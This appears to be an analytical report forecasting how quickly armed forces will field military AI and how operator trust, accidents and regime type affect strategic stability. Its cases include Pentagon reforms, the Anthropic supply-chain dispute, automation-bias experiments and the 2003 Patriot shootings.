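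If the theory is right, armed forces will field the parts of a launcher tracker in order of how much reorganisation they need, starting with those that need the least. Software that marks possible launchers on satellite images lets an analyst do the same job faster. Several agencies would have to share data, authority and blame to send a target's location from an intelligence agency to a missile in flight. An armed force could therefore have excellent image recognition for years before it had a tracker that threatened another state's second strike.

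Uneven fielding may matter more than late fielding. If one state gets a working tracker in 2030 and its rival gets good decoys in 2035, the rival will spend five years with more reason to fear a first strike. The rival would avoid those five years of added risk if both technologies arrived in 2035.

A count of equipment can also overstate what a force can do. From 2014 the Army paired its Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the helicopters could handle, so units began going to war without it. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the programme in 2024 and kept it running until 2025. An outside analyst who read the Army's papers would have counted the pairing as a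 working capability.

Organisational capacity is hard to measure in advance, and an analyst who infers low capacity from slow adoption cannot then use it to explain the slow adoption. It is better to use evidence that exists before the outcome is known, such as whether the service has written doctrine for the system, created a career path for its operators and set aside time to train them. Replicator came with no new doctrine or organisation, which a forecaster could have checked in 2023.

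### Who can block a system

Theories of bureaucratic politics, such as Allison's model of bargaining among officials, focus on who would lose from a change. Horowitz distinguishes sustaining technologies, which help people do their present jobs, from disruptive ones, which threaten those jobs. Software that sorts surveillance footage is sustaining, whereas an autonomous system for managing a battle is disruptive.

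His example of a disruptive technology is the X-47B, an experimental Navy drone that could fly from aircraft carriers. The Navy never turned it into a regular programme. In an article that the Washington think tank CNAS (2015) republished, a critic complained that the Navy was about to put both aircraft in a museum after spending $800 million and using only 20 per cent of their service life. The Navy replied that it had completed its demonstration. Either resistance from pilots or a sincere judgement that the experiment had served its purpose would explain the decision.

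Imbrie sets out four conditions for when bureaucratic politics matters:

- It matters less in a crisis, when agencies defer to the president.
- It matters more while agencies are drawing up and carrying out a policy than when a leader sets the agenda or picks an option.
- It matters more when career officials decide than when political appointees do.
- It matters less for decisions to use force than for decisions about dividing scarce money.

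By these tests, bureaucratic politics should strongly influence fielding and have less influence on the decision to attack. An analyst could therefore model offices and budgets to predict what a state will have, and something closer to a single decision-maker to predict what it will do in a crisis. The two predictions can't be fully separated, because a president in a crisis chooses among options that those offices prepared years earlier.

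American analysts often overlook bureaucracy in China. Imbrie describes state-owned arms companies that defend their budgets and turf, and says they received little technology from commercial firms. Officials also hold back data that might get their subordinates into trouble. This suggests that Chinese military AI will lag behind Chinese civilian AI. But he was writing in 2019, and by August 2026 American experts put China's best models perhaps six months or less behind America's. A forecaster would need recent procurement notices to tell how much of that progress reaches the military.

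The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond objected that the theories of the 1970s were under-specified. Those theories had no model of hierarchy, so they could not explain how the distribution of power within a government affects its decisions. They also relied on doubtful assumptions, such as that presidents and their appointees want different things and that presidents must bargain with their own subordinates.

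Explanations based on bureaucratic self-interest are a serious problem for forecasting because they can fit opposite outcomes. Self-interest could explain why the Navy dropped the X-47B, but if the Navy had kept the aircraft, it could have explained that too, as the work of the office that ran the project. A usable forecast has to specify who can block a system, what they want and who can overrule them.

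The Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, shows why it matters which institution is blocking a change. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire it and spend the money on a drone better suited to electronic warfare. The appropriations committees in Congress have repeatedly stopped it. An analyst who assumed that armed services always resist change would have expected the obstacle to be the Air Force rather than Congress.

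The designers of the Pentagon's Replicator drone program gave it no budget of its own, to avoid creating new bureaucracy. This became an obstacle because the program had to use the armed services' money, and the services insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of their officers chose the drones. Most of those delivered by the deadline were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine.

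### What cheap prediction makes scarce

When a good becomes cheaper, whatever people use with it becomes more valuable, as cheap bread raises the demand for butter. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021) applies this economic principle to machine learning, which has made prediction easier. Prediction here means filling in missing information, so it includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting the weather. Good decisions also need data and judgement, which become more valuable as prediction gets easier.

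Judgement here means knowing which outcomes one prefers. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) illustrates this with an umbrella. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

War makes both data and judgement scarce. Wars are rare, each differs from the last, and the enemy tries to corrupt the data. Ministers, services and allies disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay examines eight conditions that favour machine learning, drawn up by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, including clear goals, plentiful examples and a problem that changes slowly. He finds that war makes almost all of them hard to meet. The easiest is tolerance of error, since armed forces accept many mistakes, though not in nuclear operations.

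On this account, we should expect armed forces to adopt AI first in work that most resembles that of a business, such as logistics, administration and intelligence processing. We should also expect them to need people more, because somebody has to gather the data and set the goals. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, even though autonomous equipment had become easier to get. In *Artificial intelligence in war*, a short Brookings version of the argument for policymakers, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary to change any problem that AI becomes good at solving.

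### Software that must work the first time

The article on Mars and Venus revives a 1980s argument against the Strategic Defense Initiative, which planned automated missile defences. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the initiative's software and published his reasons.

The missile defence software would have to tell warheads from decoys, but nobody could be certain how either would behave until the battle began, and the enemy could change them on the day. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. Large programs always contain errors, and armed forces normally fix them while the programs are in use. Parnas recalled programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile defence war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for repairs.

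He also thought the organisation running the programme was too busy promoting it to judge the quality of its own work. People told him they knew the software could not be built but wanted the programme to continue because it might pay for good research.

THAAD, a much narrower missile defence, eventually entered service after 16 years in which its developers could find and fix its faults. It failed its tests for years, and its manufacturer blamed rushed development and poor quality control, but American forces in the Middle East now depend on it.

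Parnas's argument applies most strongly to systems that must work on first use. Ukraine can approve a cheap drone in as little as two weeks because soldiers stop using the ones that fail. A disarming strike happens once and has to be almost perfect, whereas a missile defence that stopped only half of the incoming missiles might still be worth having. His argument may therefore be even stronger against a tracker meant for a first strike than against the missile defence he was criticising. Governments might still buy such a tracker, since they sometimes buy systems that experts distrust.

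### Longer wars instead of quicker ones

If data and judgement remain scarce, better AI may not bring quick victories. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect wars full of uncertainty, friction and controversy, which may drag on without a clear result.

The war with Iran gives this some support. According to an American official, computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Steckler judges that this speed did not lead to strategic success. The campaign suggests that fast targeting is not enough to win a war, but it cannot show that AI prolongs wars, because too many other things affect the outcome.

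Whether AI also makes war more likely is harder to predict. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024) uses the standard bargaining model, in which two states want the same thing and could divide it. Because war destroys lives and resources, some division is better for both than fighting. They fight mainly because they are uncertain about each other's strength, expected losses or willingness to keep a bargain. AI can change the states' power, losses, demands and uncertainty all at once.

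In a hypothetical example, a territory is worth 100 and the stronger of two states has a 60 per cent chance of winning it in a war. If war costs each side 10, the stronger state will accept any deal that gives it at least 50. The weaker state wrongly believes the chances are even, so it will give up at most 60, and the two can still agree on a deal. If drones and software cut the cost of war to 2 for each side, the stronger state will demand at least 58 and the weaker will offer at most 52, so the same mistake now leads to war.

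AI also makes such mistakes more likely, because a state that reveals how its software works may help its rival defeat it. Expecting a long war could have the opposite effect. If each government expected to lose 20 by fighting, both would accept any deal between 40 and 70. The outcome is worst when a government expects a quick war with small losses but ends up in a long one.

A longer conventional war has mixed effects on nuclear stability. Leaders have more time to think than they would if a faster war led to a hurried launch decision. But each extra week of fighting is another chance to hit a command network that also serves nuclear forces.

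### Loosening the rules

The Pentagon is now trying to remove many of the causes of delay. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He ordered the department's AI office to get the latest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement not set by law. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend.

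The strategy also ties funding for AI projects mainly to how much people use them and how much they help missions. Exercises that leave out AI may lose money. These rules should weaken the resistance that bureaucratic theories predict, but they could also encourage use for its own sake. For example, a unit worried about its exercise budget could switch the software on and ignore its advice.

The Pentagon has also abolished its slow formal process for deciding what a new weapon must do, and has put each family of programmes under a single executive. Steckler sees drawbacks in both reforms. The old process gave companies a clearer idea of what to build. The new executives take on contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity work that several teams used to share, and the department has lost about 8 per cent of its civilian staff. The F-35 fighter has had a single joint office since 2001 but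 still suffered more than a decade of delays.

Testing took the deepest cut when the Pentagon ordered its testing office in May 2025 to shed nearly 74 per cent of its staff and 80 per cent of its budget. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The New Iron Triangle* that the Pentagon is giving up reliability to gain speed and capability. It cites the Littoral Combat Ship, for which the Navy bypassed the usual acquisition process. The Navy began retiring the ships after less than a decade of service.

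Hegseth's strategy contains an answer to this criticism. Operators will try systems in the field and report faults within days, and developers will send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. That may work well for software soldiers use every day, but it cannot work for a system whose first real use would be in a nuclear crisis. Weaker testing of a launcher tracker would allow a larger gap between the true chance of destroying a launcher and the figure leaders see.

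The most ambitious reorganisation is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives target dates of 1 October 2027 for initial capability and 7 January for choosing a commander. A new combatant command requires a law. If Congress does not pass one, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

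Adoption-capacity theory gives some reason for optimism, because the plan includes robotics careers and a permanent organisation, which Replicator lacked. Bureaucratic politics gives a reason for doubt. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component of the command, so the services will keep some influence over it. The October 2027 target is for the organisation, and a headquarters can open before it has many drones to command, so an analyst should forecast its forces separately.

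### Depending on private suppliers

Armed forces increasingly depend on AI that private companies design for other customers. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that companies innovate best when the state leaves them alone, but they may then refuse to develop what the state wants, or may sell their technology to a rival. Tighter control reduces those risks but makes the companies somewhat less useful. Johansen and Kruck expect governments to impose hard rules when technology is changing fast and competition between powers is intense, but they do not expect any arrangement to satisfy a government for long.

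The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is an example of this. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January strategy required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a digest of the court's opinion, he gave the company until 27 February to agree, and it refused. On 3 March he declared its products a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered their removal within 180 days.

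The Pentagon holds that government officials, not company executives, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Hegseth pointed out that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use its missiles. Officials said Anthropic had at first presented 25 pages of restrictions. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for AI, argued that the company could alter Claude's safeguards. He also said an executive's questions about Claude's role in a military operation had made him doubt whether the company would keep the software running. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

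Anthropic says the government retaliated against it for opposing those two uses, misused a national security law and avoided the normal process for cancelling contracts. It told the court that it has no back door or remote "kill switch", and suggested that the episode with the executive was a misunderstanding.

Courts have reached different conclusions about two separate designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute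 could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was listed as ongoing in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

A military capability can depend on a contract that ends within weeks. In July the Air Force told its contractors to remove all Anthropic software by 1 September, but within a month it told them they did not have to do so yet. By August, officials said that rival models had replaced Claude on nearly all the military systems that had used it. The military had also stopped using Claude in Maven, the software that suggests targets. But the National Security Agency kept experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in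 software.

This suggests that language models are fairly easy to replace for analysis but harder for hacking. However, the officials who reported the successful switch worked for the department that had ordered it. A better test would be whether Maven could still process 5,000 targets a day without Claude.

Michael said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely so heavily on one supplier. If two interchangeable suppliers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of dropping out in a given year, the chance of losing both would be 1 per cent. Departures over principle would not be independent, because several companies might object to the same use. The dissenting judge warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation.

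If the Pentagon prevails, any limits on autonomous weapons will have to come from law and military policy. If companies can keep their own limits, forecasters will also have to predict what a few firms are willing to sell.

### The sceptics and the AI of 2026

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before ChatGPT existed, and some sceptical claims have held up poorly. Lindsay joked in 2023 that war "at machine speed" would always be ten years away. Three years later, AI was helping the United States to process thousands of targets a day. He also called judgement a human task, but language models can now compare plans and work through long assignments as agents. Those tasks are much closer to judgement than recognising a tank is.

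Adoption has also been fast where it needs little reorganisation. Nextgov reported almost 1.7 million users in July for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's service for commercial AI models. The department has about three million military and civilian personnel. But a clerk can use a chatbot without changing how an army fights, so this is weak evidence of how quickly armed forces will adopt autonomous weapons.

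Parnas's argument holds up better. Even if AI could write the entire missile-defence program and prove that it met its specification, his objection would still apply. He said he would not know what such a proof meant, because nobody could specify what the program had to do. A better model might handle an unfamiliar trick by reasoning about it, but nobody could be sure of that before the rival used it. The problem of judgement also partly remains. A model can rank options once a government has decided what it wants from a war, but ministers and allies will still disagree about that.

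AI shortens only some stages of fielding. It can speed up the writing of software, and *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has had guidance on this since 8 September. A hypothetical weapon might need two years of development, one of contracting, two of testing, and two of training and reorganisation. If AI cuts development to six months and reforms cut contracting to six months, the total falls from seven years to five. If officials also cut testing to six months, it falls to three and a half. Cutting testing would save as much time as using AI in development, but it would leave more faults for users to discover. AI-run simulations might speed up testing, though they would include only the enemy tricks that somebody had thought of.

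War changes how long fielding takes. Steckler expects that a total war with a rival such as China would reduce most of the barriers but leave shortages of factories and parts. Before the 2022 war, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. An analyst therefore needs one forecast for a crisis that could turn nuclear within days, when only what units have on the first day matters, and another for a long conventional war, when fielding would speed up and the rules would probably loosen further.

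The next table gives rough peacetime estimates for the United States. They are judgements based on the cases above, not measurements.

| Use of AI | Likely causes of delay | Time to real use |
|---|---|---|
| Language model on an existing network | Contracts and security approval | Days to months |
| Cheap drone with AI guidance, in large numbers | Factories, parts and training | One to three years |
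| Large autonomous combat aircraft | Testing, pilots' resistance and rival programmes | Three to seven years |
| Tracker that guides weapons to moving launchers | Links between agencies and a lack of wartime data | Five years or more, and perhaps never reliable enough to disarm a rival |

What Congress does about the Autonomous Warfare Command will soon provide evidence about the second and third rows. If it gives the command a legal basis and its own budget, the systems in those rows could arrive sooner. If the command has to depend on other organizations for its authority and money, Replicator is the better guide to when they will arrive.

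## Accounting for trust, accidents and type of regime

The same AI system can make war more likely when one armed force uses it and less likely when another does. Much depends on how much its operators trust it and on what their government fears, which may include its own officers. A forecast of what an armed force will field, and when, doesn't account for these factors.

### Trust that rises and falls

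Horowitz thinks that those who expect AI to undermine strategic stability and those who don't could both be right, at different times. People's opinion of a technology often changes independently of its performance. He divides the life of a military use of AI into three periods according to the gap between opinion and performance.

At first, users rate the system above its real performance. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence should raise doubts. A warning officer might pass on a false alarm, or a government that overrated its surveillance might take more chances in a crisis. Horowitz considers this early period the most dangerous for strategic stability, though the danger is low if the technology disappoints so badly that armed forces don't field it.

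Accidents and disappointments then lower users' opinion while the technology keeps improving. This produces a trust gap, a period in which users rate the technology below its real performance and may refuse useful help. If software could expose a false alarm early, leaders who ignored it would lose the extra time to think. Horowitz's example is the American Civil War, when leading Union generals distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. Distrust was only one obstacle, because the army's ordnance chief also objected to the cost of repeating rifles and the ammunition they would use.

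In the last period, calibration, experience brings opinion into line with performance, and both kinds of mistake become less likely.

Improving a system can therefore reduce stability for a while before increasing it. Suppose a program misreads 10 per cent of cases and its operators catch four out of five of its errors, so that 2 per cent of cases go wrong. An improved version misreads 4 per cent, but operators who have come to trust it catch 35 per cent of the errors, so 2.6 per cent of cases go wrong. If the program later misreads 1 per cent and its operators learn to catch half of those errors, 0.5 per cent of cases go wrong.

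Horowitz calls his curve notional and gives exceptions. Expectations of DVD and MP3 players, for example, rose steadily with their quality because the products improved in small steps. An accident can also turn officials against a technology before its users have learned to judge it. He thinks something similar helped cause the "AI winters", when funding dried up after AI failed to meet high hopes.

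How this life cycle ends is also uncertain. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a similar one that ends in renewed but more stable overconfidence. If that is right, mature systems would still pose some danger after people had stopped worrying about them.

Operators of nuclear systems may find it especially hard to calibrate their trust, because they see few mistakes to learn from. A warning program that produced one false alarm every five years on average would have a 37 per cent chance of producing none in its first five years. Frequent updates make calibration harder, since operators may have learned to judge a version that is no longer in use. The Pentagon aims to supply new commercial models within 30 days of release, which could have this effect.

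Whether distrust is harmful depends on what the system does. Horowitz suggests that a small trust gap could be a useful hedge in detecting missile attacks, because people who question a good algorithm are less prone to automation bias. Distrust could be even more useful with a launcher tracker. In the earlier example of 20 launchers, a government that believed its tracker's success rate was 95 per cent, when it was really 99 per cent, would want a prize about eight times as large before it attacked. Its rival might still fear the tracker.

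Like explanations based on bureaucratic self-interest, the three periods can fit any outcome unless an analyst measures opinion and performance separately beforehand.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Some of the best-known evidence on automation bias comes from experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes one in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and press a button whenever one of 100 events occurred.

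Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to report six events and gave a false instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses, partly calculated from the averages Skitka reports.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
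|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not report | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a false instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved performance overall. Students who had it got about 11 more of the ordinary events right and about six fewer of the other 12. But this counts every mistake as equally serious. If a mistake on one of those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on an ordinary one, the aid would have done more harm than good. In a nuclear warning centre, accepting one false alarm could do far more harm than many small delays.

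The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it reported 81 per cent of events when it reported 94 per cent. By Horowitz's definition they were in a trust gap, yet they followed about two-thirds of its false instructions. How much officers say they trust a system may therefore be a poor guide to how they will use it. The students who most felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

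In another experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and Skitka found no significant difference in their errors. The pairs missed 31 per cent of the events that the aid failed to report. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, but people in a real command post have other work too.

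Ordering students to check every instruction did not help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Training that explained automation bias reduced the number of false instructions students followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed just as many unreported events. A government's promise to keep a human in the loop therefore does not guarantee that the human will notice a mistake.

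Professional pilots made similar errors. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots in one simulation shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they could have checked five other indicators. Afterwards they said the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested for automation bias in a military task by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing, and made its advice right or wrong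 at random.

Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. They interpret this to mean that novices are averse to AI, people who know a little are overconfident, and people who know a lot have better judgement. If they are right, people in the same unit may be in different periods of Horowitz's curve. The Pentagon's chatbot service, which has almost 1.7 million users, may have given many people just enough experience to become overconfident.

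But respondents who changed their answers were not necessarily making a mistake. In the practice rounds, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, little better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The experiment therefore cannot show that 25 per cent was too much trust or that 16 per cent was the right amount. The expert end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions perfectly.

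A separate result supports education more strongly. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose with background in AI, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system engaged 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, but two were friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory study, reports that Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crew that fired on the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide.

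Hawley blames choices that the Army and its contractors had made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practised set drills more than judgement, and the Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. This fits Horowitz's early period, although Patriot had been in service for about 20 years. Overconfidence can evidently last a long time, or return when a system is used for a new task.

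Automation bias was only part of the problem. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. Exercises had already revealed the fault, and the board was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix it permanently. Patriot batteries also had poor connections to other radars, so even a crew that doubted the software would have had little information to check it against.

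The proportion of friendly targets, 18 per cent, is a misleading measure of how often the system failed. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The proportion was high because there were so few enemy missiles. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at the same areas, with all else equal, friendly aircraft would have made up about 2 per cent of the targets. The Army had designed a largely automatic procedure for heavy missile attacks, then used it in a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

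The same automation helped crews engage all nine threatening missiles, none of which caused damage or casualties. More human control might have saved the aircraft, but it might also have let a missile through.

The US Navy had chosen more human control for Aegis, a ship-based air-defence system with similar automation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the two in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. The Navy assigned several trained sailors to identify aircraft and taught them that parts of the system could fail. Yet in 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian ships, reported that it was military and descending.

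Formal rules about human control are a poor guide to how much control people exercise. In at least some of the Patriot shootings, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. An analyst who classified Patriot by its settings would have counted those crews as a safeguard.

Friendly fire remains a problem. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that an American aircraft brought down an F-16 on 4 December. The military is still investigating the F-16's loss. Until investigators establish what part automation played, these incidents should not count as evidence of automation bias.

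### Can training prevent accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are so tightly linked that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices can increase the risk by adding more interacting parts.

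The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one of his cases, from the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at another base, Volk Field in Wisconsin, sent pilots running to nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer stopped them before take-off. Sagan also stressed that organisations hide mistakes to avoid blame, which keeps them from learning.

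Kahn and colleagues recommend applying the principles of high-reliability organisations to AI. These principles come from earlier studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work with few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this to leaders who put safety first, backup equipment and staff, constant training, and a culture in which junior staff can report a problem or stop an operation.

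An AI algorithm may fail because its training data are poor, because an enemy has tampered with them, or because it meets a situation that those data don't cover. Each possibility adds interactions that designers may miss. Horowitz argues that people who think luck prevented an accidental nuclear war will see AI as inherently risky, while those who credit planning and training will find the risk more manageable. He recommends more training whichever view is right.

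The choice of theory can greatly change a forecast. Suppose a new system has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in its first year. If that risk stays constant, the chance of at least one accident in 30 years is 26 per cent. If experience reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the chance is about 9 per cent, and it would never reach 10 per cent however long the system stayed in service. The early record would barely help an analyst choose between these forecasts, because the chance of no accident in the first five years is 95 per cent if the risk stays constant and 96 per cent if it falls.

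Near misses are more common than accidents and could provide evidence sooner, but only if the organisation records them honestly. A rise in reports may mean that a system has become more dangerous or that its operators have become more willing to admit mistakes.

Patriot's later history supports Perrow and Sagan less than it first appears to. The Army revised the software and added a new command centre, then tested the changes in 2006. According to Hawley, simulated attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that led to them, were still far too frequent. But the crews had failed to meet their training objectives before the test, so the test was weak evidence about what good training could achieve, though it showed that the Army had trouble providing such training even after three deaths.

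Forecasters should therefore ask both whether good training works and whether an armed force will pay for it. Crews need instructors and training time every year, and these compete with other needs for money. In 2006 Army evaluators found no sign that units could spare the time, resources or people to train adequately on another set of digital command systems. Some officials treated the failures of Patriot operators as training problems that units could fix later, and in most cases nobody fixed them. An analyst who assumes high reliability should be able to point to the training hours and staff in the budget, and to a testing office strong enough to report bad results.

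### States that doubt their second strike

Even a well-informed government may choose a dangerous system if it thinks the alternative is worse. For this reason, Horowitz expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to take more risks with AI.

Suppose a rival has a 1 per cent chance each year of attempting a disarming strike if it is sure that retaliation would fail, and a proportionally smaller chance if it is less sure. An automatic launch system would halve the chance that retaliation fails but add a 0.1 per cent annual risk of accidental nuclear war.

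| | Confident state | Vulnerable state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that retaliation would fail | 5% | 60% |
| Annual risk of attack without automation | 0.05% | 0.60% |
| Annual risk of attack with automation | 0.025% | 0.30% |
| Annual risk of attack or accident with automation | 0.125% | 0.40% |

If both governments consider an accident as bad as an attack, the vulnerable one gains from the system and the confident one loses. Their level of trust in the system could reverse either decision. A confident state that wrongly put the risk of an accident at 0.01 per cent would adopt the system, while a vulnerable state that put it at 0.4 per cent would refuse. The rival also bears the accident risk but has no say in the decision.

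American reluctance about uncrewed nuclear vehicles and Russian interest in them fit Horowitz's argument. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, which see themselves as highly vulnerable, might also be tempted by automation. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. But the law does not require a machine to give the order. A small, poor state may also want automation but be unable to build a reliable system.

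China is a harder case, because its nuclear forces are vulnerable, yet it has agreed with the United States that humans must control nuclear weapons. Agreeing to this required little of China, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it complies. But vulnerable states also have alternatives to automation, such as enlarging their arsenals, as China has been doing.

The Soviet Union also complicates the argument, because it had thousands of nuclear warheads when it built Perimeter and so had little reason to fear losing them all. A strike that killed the leadership could still have prevented an order from reaching the surviving forces. An analyst should therefore separate a government's confidence in its weapons from its confidence in its chain of command. During the Cold War, the United States also had a system that delivered the launch order by itself once a person activated it.

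Britain has prepared for the loss of its leaders without automating the decision whether to retaliate. Each new prime minister writes sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. This works only if the prime minister trusts the commanders to follow the instructions, and some rulers do not trust their officers that far.

### Autocrats and their officers

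Many autocrats fear their own armed forces at least as much as foreign ones. To prevent a coup, they may promote officers for loyalty instead of skill, or maintain several rival forces so that none can seize power alone. These practices, which political scientists call coup-proofing, often make an armed force less effective.

Horowitz argues that AI could make autocrats less dependent on personnel who might be disloyal. A pilot can turn an aircraft against the regime, but a few loyalists in a central command post could control many uncrewed aircraft. In nuclear forces, automation could reduce the number of officers able to disobey a launch order. Autocrats might therefore accept risks that democratic leaders would refuse.

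The opposite forecast is also plausible, because an autocrat who wants personal control may be reluctant to delegate decisions to a machine. Horowitz expects some autocrats to be sceptical of AI at first for this reason, but thinks distrust of their own people could eventually matter more. Yet an autocrat who replaces a thousand soldiers with software still has to trust the people who write, update and guard it. Control from one command post would also remove the protection that rival forces provide, since plotters would need to capture only one place.

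This distrust exists in at least one nuclear power. In 2023 Xi Jinping replaced the top leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. The distrust gives him a possible motive for automation, but it is not evidence that he has acted on that motive.

Known systems give mixed support to the idea that an autocracy will replace people with machines. The uncrewed Poseidon fits it, but Perimeter and the Soviet early-warning system fit less well, because both left a decision to a human officer. Democracies automate too. The US Army and Navy served the same elected government and had similar air-defence technology, but the Army trained its crews to trust the machine, while the Navy trained them to question it. A model based only on regime type would miss this difference.

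Type of regime may have a clearer effect on how well an organisation learns. Officers who could lose their careers or their freedom for reporting bad news have a strong reason to hide software faults, and hiding them would prolong overconfidence and make accidents more likely. But open government does not guarantee honest reporting. Hawley says that when the Army asked to release the revised Patriot software, it mostly ignored the human errors and poor training that its own test had revealed.

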